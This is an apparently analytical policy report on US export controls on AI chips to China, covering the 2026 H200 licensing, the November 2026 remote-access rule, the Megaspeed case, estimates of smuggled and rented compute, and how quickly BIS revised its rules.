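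Mast made the opposing case at a hearing the day before the rule took effect. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he argued that AI helps improve AI, so whoever is ahead tends to pull further ahead. On that view, computing power sold to a rival now helps the rival more than the price suggests. According to Nextgov, he warned that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" there. The January rule does not allow free sales, but approvals for 879,000 chips in six months are much closer to free sales than the presumption of denial was.

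The fee weakens the case for selling. It serves no national security purpose, because charging for the H200 does not change whether the chip is safe to sell under the conditions. Writing about the August 2025 arrangement, the Tax Policy Center warned that a tax on these exports would encourage smuggling and give China another reason to make its own chips. Such a tax would also give the government a financial interest in approving sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

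The most serious objection is that Beijing has rationed the chips. The main argument for the rule, that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, assumes that those chips will displace Chinese ones. But China's government can admit enough H200s to help with training, where its own processors are weakest, and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei and others. China would then get the computing power it lacks without giving Nvidia the market. The reported guidance to Chinese companies closely resembles this policy, which is a strong reason to doubt the argument. Still, so few chips have arrived that neither side can yet show what the sales would do.

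## The November 2026 threshold for remote access to data centers

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that BIS would not let them buy. On November 19, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR to limit this. It requires a license for chips bound for a data center that gives companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country remote access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s.

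### Why renting a chip was not an export

A company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia sends a program and data there and gets results back. The chip stays in Malaysia, and the company receives no controlled goods, software or technical information. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover the supply of computing power over a network. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS similarly held that an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server as long as they could not download it and received none of its code.

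The opinion was much older than the AI chip controls, and it left a gap in them. From November 2023, anyone selling an H100 to Tencent for a data center in Singapore needed a license, but a Singaporean company could buy the same chip without one and rent it to Tencent. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that exporters might need a license if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction.

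The gap was publicly known by January 2025. When BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule that month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. A year later, BIS required Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen remote users of those chips in China, but it still mostly ignored Chinese companies' remote access to chips elsewhere.

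### How section 744.24 works

BIS controls the delivery of chips to data centers and did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know that it will go into a data center that supplies more than the threshold to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, uses the common shorthand that the rule treats remote access as an export. Wiley more accurately says that the rule narrows the old opinion without entirely overturning it.

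The rule, which BIS aimed at overseas data centers, seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents H100s in Texas, because nobody has exported those chips. Representative Mike Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, took a more direct approach. It would have added "remote access" to ECRA itself, defined as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection.

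Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from an exporter's deliberate failure to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Suppose a Thai data center bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for Thai customers. If it wants to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba in 2027, it will need a license, even though the chips won't move. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content isn't available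 either, so a license is still required if the chips are put into a server built in Taiwan.

The control doesn't cover separately sold HBM or the H20, so a Chinese company can still rent any number of H20s abroad.

BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for chips going to a data center that a Chinese company owns in a third country. Tencent therefore has a better chance of renting H200s in Singapore than of buying them for its own data center there.

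BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it does not consider them the same threat. ByteDance could rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend videos without a license. If it used them to train a language model, the data center would need a license. This exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can do either job and a cloud company often cannot see what its customers are running.

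New shipments needed a license from November 19. Chips already on their way could complete the journey by December 21 under certain conditions. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main penalty is trouble buying more chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the 90 days applied to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. An exporter that relied on this report could have shipped chips without a required license in the rule's first week.

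### How a fixed total ages

The faster the chip, the fewer a data center can offer before it needs a license:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 573 | 71 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 | 41 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny by the standards of the leading developers. At 40 percent of the chips' maximum 16-bit speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlling model weights. But it can still train a useful model, since OpenAI could have trained gpt-oss-120b on it in just under four months.

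BIS has treated larger amounts as unimportant before. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed a company 26.9 million TPP a year, which Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* said posed no significant security risk. The new threshold is less than half that, though the old exception did not apply to Chinese companies.

As chips improve, the threshold will cover more ordinary business. A Chinese carmaker might rent 300 B200s in Germany to run a voice assistant for its European drivers, which is below the threshold. If it switched to 300 chips that were twice as fast, the data center would need a license. This is consistent with the purpose of the rule, because the carmaker would have more computing power. But an amount of computing power that is "significant" in 2026 may be routine a few years later.

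Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a data center at the threshold could do work that would take about 6,000 H100s today. The threshold could therefore become a nuisance for ordinary customers and still be too high to prevent the training of dangerous models. BIS would need to watch both trends to keep the threshold sensible. It at least scheduled some increases in advance for the transistor limit in its foundry rule.

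The threshold also does not account for how long a customer rents chips, since TPP measures speed. A customer that rents 700 H100s for two years gets 20 percent more computation than one that rents 7,000 for two months, but only the larger cluster exceeds the threshold. The larger cluster finishes sooner, though, which matters in a race to train the best model.

### How a customer might split its use

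A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of five data centers. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the computing power in "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources and work as one. An operator therefore can't divide a large cluster among several nearby buildings and count each separately.

If the five data centers belong to unrelated operators and have no such links, the customer could use 3,500 H100s, more than four times the threshold, without any operator needing a license. Training one large model across the five sites would be very slow because the chips have to exchange so much data. Running a finished model is much easier to split, because each site can serve different users. Generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning is also much easier to split. The customer might try to join the sites with its own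 software, which could make them linked data centers, but each operator would see only its own part.

The threshold's effect also depends on how BIS adds up computing power across customers. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster says "companies". If each customer has its own limit, one data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. If the limit applies to all of them together, a second such customer would put the data center over it. Morrison Foerster advised data center operators to consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing power separate from everyone else's, and identified the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power as key subjects for public comment.

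A customer could also hide its identity by renting through a reseller. The rule covers indirect access, so a data center operator needs a license if it knowingly rents 5,000 chips to a Singaporean reseller for use by Chinese companies. But the operator has to find out who the reseller's customers are, and the reseller may lie.

### The requirement for five more countries

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement doesn't depend on the 12,000,000 threshold or on whether the data center has Chinese customers. Its main purpose is to stop smugglers from buying chips in these countries and sending them on to China, which a limit on remote access wouldn't prevent.

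Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Under this exemption, Microsoft can bring H100s to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Like any other company, Microsoft would still need a license under section 744.24 to rent more than 758 of those H100s to Alibaba.

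The exemption has a security rationale because American officials can investigate American companies more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and over European or Japanese companies that want to build in the region. Because the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, smugglers have a reason to set up an American parent company. The reports could help BIS notice an unfamiliar company that suddenly buys many chips.

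The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and threatened them with penalties including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A government that wants American chips therefore has good reason to police its data centers, though it may not know how much policing would satisfy Washington.

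### The Megaspeed affair

BIS released the rule three days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He left after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. US authorities were examining allegations that Megaspeed had evaded export controls by sending large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed told the Associated Press that its business was "legitimate and lawful" and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

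Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company that carries Alice Huang's Chinese name. By November 2023 an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman held her shares. Megaspeed's assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion by the end of 2024.

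Singapore began investigating the company in February 2025, including for possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport, but decided they did not have enough evidence that she had committed a crime. They suspected she had played down her role at the company. According to press reports, some American officials believed she was a Chinese spy. The Attorney General said the Justice Department had not reached that conclusion, and Beijing rejected the claim.

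The case shows how hard it is to apply a rule based on headquarters. Since late 2023, public records have listed Megaspeed as a Singapore company with a Singaporean owner, so an exporter that checked only the company register would have found no Chinese parent. A short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) cited an employee who said Alice Huang was still in charge, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

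Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but the government had started work on the problem months earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the gap. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that a new rule might come as early as September. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its purpose.

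### Who wrote the rule, and why BIS did not ask first

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". On the day BIS announced the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Nvidia needed "a dramatic shake-up" and questioned whether it had a culture of complying with export controls.

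Other departments always have a say in these rules, and Treasury has long traced hidden owners for its financial sanctions. But BIS has the engineers and advisory committees that help set chip thresholds, and it will have to interpret this one and decide license applications. It isn't clear which department can explain to a data center operator why the limit is 12 million rather than 6 million or 24 million.

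BIS again issued the rule without taking public comments first, and will accept them until January 19, 2027. It usually justifies this by arguing that buyers would stockpile chips, but that argument is weaker for remote access because buyers can't store rented computing time and BIS can require a data center to stop supplying it. A week before the rule took effect, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people who said Chinese companies were hurrying to rent capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. Existing services above the threshold need a license by February, so unless BIS grants one, renting early gained these companies three months at most.

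Three months is long enough to finish training some models, and a longer public debate would have given developers more time to do so. The stockpiling argument also remains strong for the five-country requirement, because smugglers can store chips. BIS could have imposed that requirement immediately and proposed the remote access threshold separately.

### First assessments

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and it is right on the main point. It made little sense to require a license when a Chinese company owned the chips in a foreign data center but not when it rented the whole data center from someone else, since the computing power was the same in both cases.

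The law firm Morrison Foerster said BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. This matters because the government can still bring cases over past exports. An operator accused of an old violation could cite the 2009 opinion, and Wiley says export controls did not bar this kind of remote access before the new rule. An operator that rented an entire data center to a Chinese company for years may have a weaker defense, since BIS could argue that the company was the real user of the chips.

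AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Nvidia had also reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. The $12.58 billion figure is an early count from one firm, and some of the delayed business may resume once BIS starts granting licenses.

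Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, wrote that Huang was back in charge of Nvidia by early December, but that things would not go back to how they were. They also wrote that SemiAnalysis's data showed that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling is a problem on the same scale as the licensed H200 sales, and the five-country requirement may matter more than the threshold for remote access.

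SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models in China and running them in data centers abroad. Beijing already wants the H200s it allows into China to be used mainly for training. Running models is also the easiest work to divide among several data centers, each below 12,000,000 TPP.

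## How fast the revisions came, what they missed and what they got wrong

BIS took almost a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 to China, about 16 months to restrict the H20, and more than four years to limit remote access to chips abroad. It acted each time without first asking for public comment, so the ordinary rulemaking procedure did not cause the delays. In the meantime, Chinese companies legally bought and rented more computing power through these gaps than smugglers brought into the country, according to the best available estimates.

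### From gap to fix

| Gap | Publicly known | Closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 sold just below the transfer-rate limit | November 8, 2022 | October 17, 2023 (new thresholds released) | 343 |
| H20 sold just below the 2023 thresholds | Late November 2023 | April 9, 2025 (letter to Nvidia) | About 500 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | October 7, 2022 | November 19, 2026 (section 744.24) | 1,504 |
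| Foundry orders from customers who hid the real buyer | October 2024 | January 2025 (foundry rule) | About 90 |
| Doubt about sales to Chinese companies outside China | May 13, 2025 | May 31, 2026 (guidance) | 383 |

Choosing the starting dates took some judgment. A Reuters story on the A800, carried by Euronews and dated November 8, 2022, already gave the chip's transfer rate, taken from a Chinese distributor's website. For remote access, the table's count starts at the first chip controls, because BIS had said in 2009 that it did not control rented computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that the Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 to make cloud companies identify their customers. Counting from that proposal instead would still give a delay of almost three years.

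The closing dates are also simplifications. Nvidia had to follow the 2023 thresholds from October 23, when BIS sent it a letter, while other companies had to follow them from November 17. The H20 restriction lasted about four months before the government began granting licenses.

Notice and comment has no standard length, but BIS's record allows a rough estimate. BIS published its revision of the October 2022 rule, with replies to comments, 375 days after the original. It published an update to the October 2023 rules, with its first replies, a little under six months after those rules. At that pace, and with the APA's 30-day wait added, a proposal would become a binding rule in roughly 200 to 400 days. Rules elsewhere in the government can take much longer. In 2009, GAO studied 16 and found that they took about four years on average, including drafting.

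BIS therefore took about as long to restrict the A800 as an agency might have taken if it had proposed a rule promptly and held a full comment period. The exemption from prior comment still saved time, because if BIS had only proposed the new thresholds in October 2023, Nvidia could have kept selling the A800 and H800 for another 200 to 400 days. But it saves time only after officials have agreed on a text. BIS officials told GAO that they began developing the first chip rule in spring 2022, about half a year before they released it.

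### Why each fix took so long

BIS mainly lacked a better test when the A800 appeared. It spent the year collecting comments and developing new parameters with its advisory committees, and it extended the controls to many more countries in the same rule. It could have deleted the 600 GB/s condition within weeks or sent Nvidia another letter. But some of that time was well spent, since the H800 kept all of the H100's TPP, while the H20, designed for the later thresholds, has 15 percent of it.

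Lack of technical knowledge is a weaker explanation for the H20. Press reports described the chip before it went on sale, and the Commerce Secretary had publicly threatened to control redesigned chips the day after they appeared. Officials may have underrated its fast memory at first, because running a model mattered less to AI progress before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That could explain some of the delay, but not why the government restricted the chip in April 2025 and then agreed in July to license it. The main cause was that officials in two administrations had not decided whether they wanted China to have it.

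Remote access was legally harder, since BIS had to work around its own 2009 opinion. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the training of the most advanced models for outsiders from May 2025, but the new administration dropped it without a replacement, which added a delay of about 18 months. By the time BIS was ready to act, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the remote access rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China to exploit.

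BIS can move quickly, as it did on the foundry gap. It wrote to TSMC within weeks of the discovery of a TSMC die in a Huawei processor, and it had a complex rule ready about two months later. It moved fast partly because there was physical evidence of a serious breach, no large American chip designer stood to lose sales to China, and the administration had to leave office on January 20.

Short staffing probably contributed a little to the delays. According to GAO, BIS's annual funding grew by $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but BIS used most of the recent increases to enforce controls after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to set up its new office for communications supply chains. The part of BIS that writes the chip rules hardly grew. A staff shortage could plausibly explain late replies to comments and guidance that arrived a year after exporters needed it, but it is a poor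 explanation for taking 16 months over a letter.

### What China bought legally

ChinaTalk added up China's legal chip purchases in 2026, mostly using Epoch AI's sales estimates. To compare different chips, it converted them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's.

| Chip designed to stay outside the controls | Estimated number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
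|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

These four chips add up to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimated all of China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips since 2020 at just over 460,000, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The rest is almost entirely A100s that Chinese companies bought before October 2022. By this estimate, about 86 percent of the computing power China legally imported came in chips that American companies had designed to fall outside the controls. The estimate is fairly reliable because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales.

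H100-equivalents also understate the H20's usefulness, because its strength is its memory. Memory bandwidth is the better comparison for generating text for one user at a time, and China's 1.5 million H20s have about as much of it in total as 1.8 million H100s.

The best-known product of the A800 and H800 gap is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. Those chips amount to less than 2 percent of the H800s that China is thought to have bought. The figures are DeepSeek's own and leave out earlier experiments, so they understate the chips needed to develop the model. The training run still confirms BIS's 2023 conclusion that cutting the transfer rate had not made the H800 unsuitable for training advanced AI. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to keep the exchange of data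 from delaying the calculations.

The new thresholds came out in October 2023. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on chips that it could no longer have bought legally. A late revision stops new sales but doesn't affect the chips a buyer already has.

### What China rented

Renting chips had become common by May 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research organization. Alibaba and ByteDance were using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so together they total 540 million, which is 45 times the threshold that BIS set in November 2026.

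Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarized. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents remotely, more than they had from any other source. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, added an allowance for undiscovered ones, and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges, which gave a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million for the total. ChinaTalk called this its most uncertain figure, and none of the four big American cloud companies would tell it what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

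It also said the rented chips were probably of little use for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centers. That seems wrong. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and the Carnegie Endowment's examples include large-scale training on rented chips.

### Buying before a deadline

BIS's main reason for skipping public comment before issuing a rule is that buyers would stock up. The AI Diffusion Rule is close to a test of this, because companies had four months between its publication and the compliance date. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2025, two months before the deadline, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366 percent more than a year earlier.

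This fits BIS's argument but does not prove it. Malaysia was building data centers anyway, companies feared new American tariffs, and the figures do not show who used the computers. Much of the equipment may have gone to the legitimate customers that the country quotas would have limited.

Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by August 2024, four months before BIS restricted it. BIS had not proposed the restriction in advance, but this secrecy did not prevent stockpiling because buyers could guess what was coming. Epoch AI found that in 2026 Huawei was still using stockpiles of foreign HBM, along with smuggled memory and slower substitutes. Even so, the control seems to have had an effect. HBM was the main limit on Huawei's production, and Epoch AI expected the company to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

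### What smugglers brought in

A revision can fix a badly drawn threshold, but it does not stop smuggling, which the rules already forbid. A stricter threshold can make smuggling more profitable.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI counted the same chips in two ways:

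- **Diversion.** It collected indictments and press investigations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and for undetected cases, and arrived at about 530,000.
- **Resale.** It multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each might handle in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass that market. This gave about 700,000.

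The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two documented cases also account for almost 90 percent of the 282,000. One is the indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, of which prosecutors explicitly traced $510 million of servers to China. The other is a difference of 50,000 chips between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centers. Neither set of allegations had been proved when Epoch AI published its estimate.

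Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if sellers described their supplies honestly. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 solely because of news about the Supermicro case.

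These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its resale calculation on the CNAS method. Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries sometimes record re-exported goods differently, so the gap may not all be contraband. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its own count almost certainly understated the problem.

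### China's total, and how much came through the gaps

Adding the pieces together, ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | How the controls applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Mostly chips designed to fall outside them |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Legal before November 2026 |
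| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Illegal |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Indirectly, through limits on factories and memory |

About 1.4 million H100-equivalents, half of the total, came from redesigned chips and remote access. That is three times ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling and about twice Epoch AI's. The ranges are wide enough that smuggling could have been the larger source, but the central estimates suggest that more computing power came through channels BIS's rules allowed than through smuggling.

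In a companion article, ChinaTalk instead estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The match gives only limited support to that figure, because the result depends heavily on what share of China's chips are working at any moment. ChinaTalk assumed 20 percent, and each percentage point of difference changes the total by roughly 186,000 chips.

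Epoch AI's customs data offer some further support, suggesting that about 10 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese chips, compared with 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure, excluding remote access, is about 9 percent of the world total. Epoch AI estimated that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s.

China's small share is consistent with the controls working, but it does not show how much China would have bought without them. American cloud companies also spend far more on chips than Chinese ones do.

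### Corrections after the fact

When an agency skips prior comment, it finds its mistakes after the rule is published. The October 2022 rule covered so many products containing advanced chips that exporters thought it might apply to internet routers. A year later, BIS explained that it had not meant to control such equipment and replaced the broad wording with specific entries on the control list. If BIS had proposed the rule first, a router maker could have pointed out the problem in a comment.

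BIS corrected the October 2023 rules in April 2024. That year it also created a license exception that let companies send some advanced non-data-center chips to certain countries, but not China, without notifying BIS first. BIS published its foundry rule on January 16, 2025, and had to correct it within a month. According to PolicyRisk, the correction took effect on February 11, three days before its publication, and BIS accepted comments until March 14. The correction also reprinted the note that has "below" where BIS meant "above". That same winter, BIS had to replace its definition of advanced memory after about six weeks.

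Comments might not have caught all of these mistakes. A memory maker would probably have noticed that BIS's figures did not match real memory, but it might have kept quiet because the definition left its factories out.

BIS also explained its rules through frequently asked questions (FAQs) on its website. After the October 2022 rule, it held an hour-long public briefing, trained its staff to answer questions, and updated the FAQs as needed. One commenter complained that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule. FAQs are quick and useful, but companies have to keep checking them because BIS can change them without amending the regulations.

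Guidance can matter as much as a rule. Exporters waited 383 days for the May 2026 guidance, which confirmed that the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

BIS's record on answering comments is mixed. It replied at length to comments on the October 2022 rule, but not until a year after issuing it. In April 2024 it answered some of the comments on the October 2023 rules, but it was still reviewing the rest that October, a year after releasing the rules. Two days before the comment period on the AI Diffusion Rule closed, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

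### What GAO found

Between February and December 2024, GAO reviewed the October 2022 and October 2023 rules. It sorted the complaints in public comments and its own interviews into ten categories. Companies complained about the lack of time, the complexity of the rules, and the cost of new compliance staff and outside lawyers. Some had thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation of the rules. Others said foreign companies were replacing American parts to avoid the controls.

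The people GAO interviewed did not agree on which problem was worst. Two companies said that poor coordination with allies hurt makers of chipmaking equipment more than chip designers, because the equipment makers have strong foreign competitors. Some interviewees said BIS had improved over time, but they wanted it to return to issuing proposed rules and answer questions faster. BIS officials replied that they might continue to use interim final rules.

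GAO also reported that BIS had expected about 3,000 notifications a year under the 2023 exception for chips just below the main limit, but had received 66 by late 2024, about a year after the exception began. Changes in 2024 removed the need for some notifications, and BIS may have forecast badly. But Nvidia had also designed its new data center chips for China to fall below the range that the exception covered, so officials never received notifications for the most important borderline chips.

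The review shows that many of the burdens of hurried revisions fell on companies that were trying to comply, but it does not establish whether the speed was justified.

### Would faster revision have worked?

Supporters of fast revision can make a good case from the table of delays that BIS had the right tool but used it too late. If BIS had closed the A800 and H20 gaps in 90 days, as it did with the foundries, China would have received roughly 330,000 fewer H100-equivalents, assuming steady sales of the A800 and H800. That is about 12 percent of ChinaTalk's total, and a much larger share of the memory bandwidth that China uses to run models.

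The actual effect would have been smaller, because buyers look for substitutes. Epoch AI cited a Financial Times report that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, when BIS was blocking the H20. Nvidia might also have designed another chip.

Some critics object that any published threshold invites redesign, however quickly BIS changes it. Nvidia told Reuters that its redesigned chip, the A800, went into production in the third quarter of 2022. Nvidia's third quarter ended on October 30, so it was making the chip within about three weeks of the October 2022 rule's release, and possibly before it, which is faster than any agency can revise a rule. Keeping the threshold out of the regulations did not help much either. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a chip for China with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the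 1,400 GB/s limit that Intel had described to its customers in April.

But chipmakers have to give up performance to get a chip below a threshold, and how much they give up depends on the threshold. Nvidia gave up almost nothing useful to get the H800 below the 2022 limits. It gave up 85 percent of the H100's computing speed to get the H20 below the 2023 limits, and the chip that Reuters described has about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. A threshold that measures the right thing can do a lot of good even if every chipmaker designs around it. The objection also barely applies to remote access, the largest gap, which had no threshold to design around until November 2026.

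A third view is that constant change does more harm than any particular threshold. Companies plan data centers years ahead, and the Carnegie Endowment reported that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. The November 2026 rule gave the data centers' operators 90 days to get a license. The changes have hurt allies too. Morrison Foerster recalled that industry and partner governments had protested the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS dropped it.

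Instability can also weaken the controls, as the 383 days of doubt about Chinese companies abroad showed. But the table does not show that stability is good in itself. BIS left the main chip thresholds unchanged between November 2023 and April 2025, which gave exporters the predictability they had asked for, and Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s during that time.

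## Congress and limits on the agency's discretion

Under current law, BIS can change a chip threshold after notifying two congressional committees, and it doesn't have to wait for their response. Congress imposed a stricter procedure on computer exports in 1997. In December 2026, it was preparing to go further for AI chips by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

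### The computer threshold of 1997

The defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. If any reviewing department objected within 10 days, the exporter needed a license.

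To raise the threshold, the President had to send Congress a report and then wait 180 days. The report had to explain how easily buyers could get computers with performance between the old and new thresholds from other countries, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. Congress could pass a law to block the increase during the wait, but the President did not need its approval.

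In July 1999 President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS, but the required wait delayed it until January 2000. Before then, Apple released a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded the old limit. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. By early 2002 Clinton and George W. Bush had raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original figure.

The increase of 2016 followed the same procedure with a newer measure, "adjusted peak performance", which counts only 64-bit calculations:

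adjusted peak performance = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weighting factor

In December 2015 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of about 40 countries, agreed to raise the limit on computer performance from 8.0 to 12.5 weighted teraflops. Ordinary server processors have a weighting factor of 0.3, so for a computer built from them, the limit rose from about 27 trillion to about 42 trillion operations per second. The President had to report to Congress and wait 60 days before the change could take effect, and BIS put the new limit into its regulations in September 2016, nine months after the agreement. By contrast, BIS took 38 days after President Trump's announcement to open case-by-case review to chips such as the H200.

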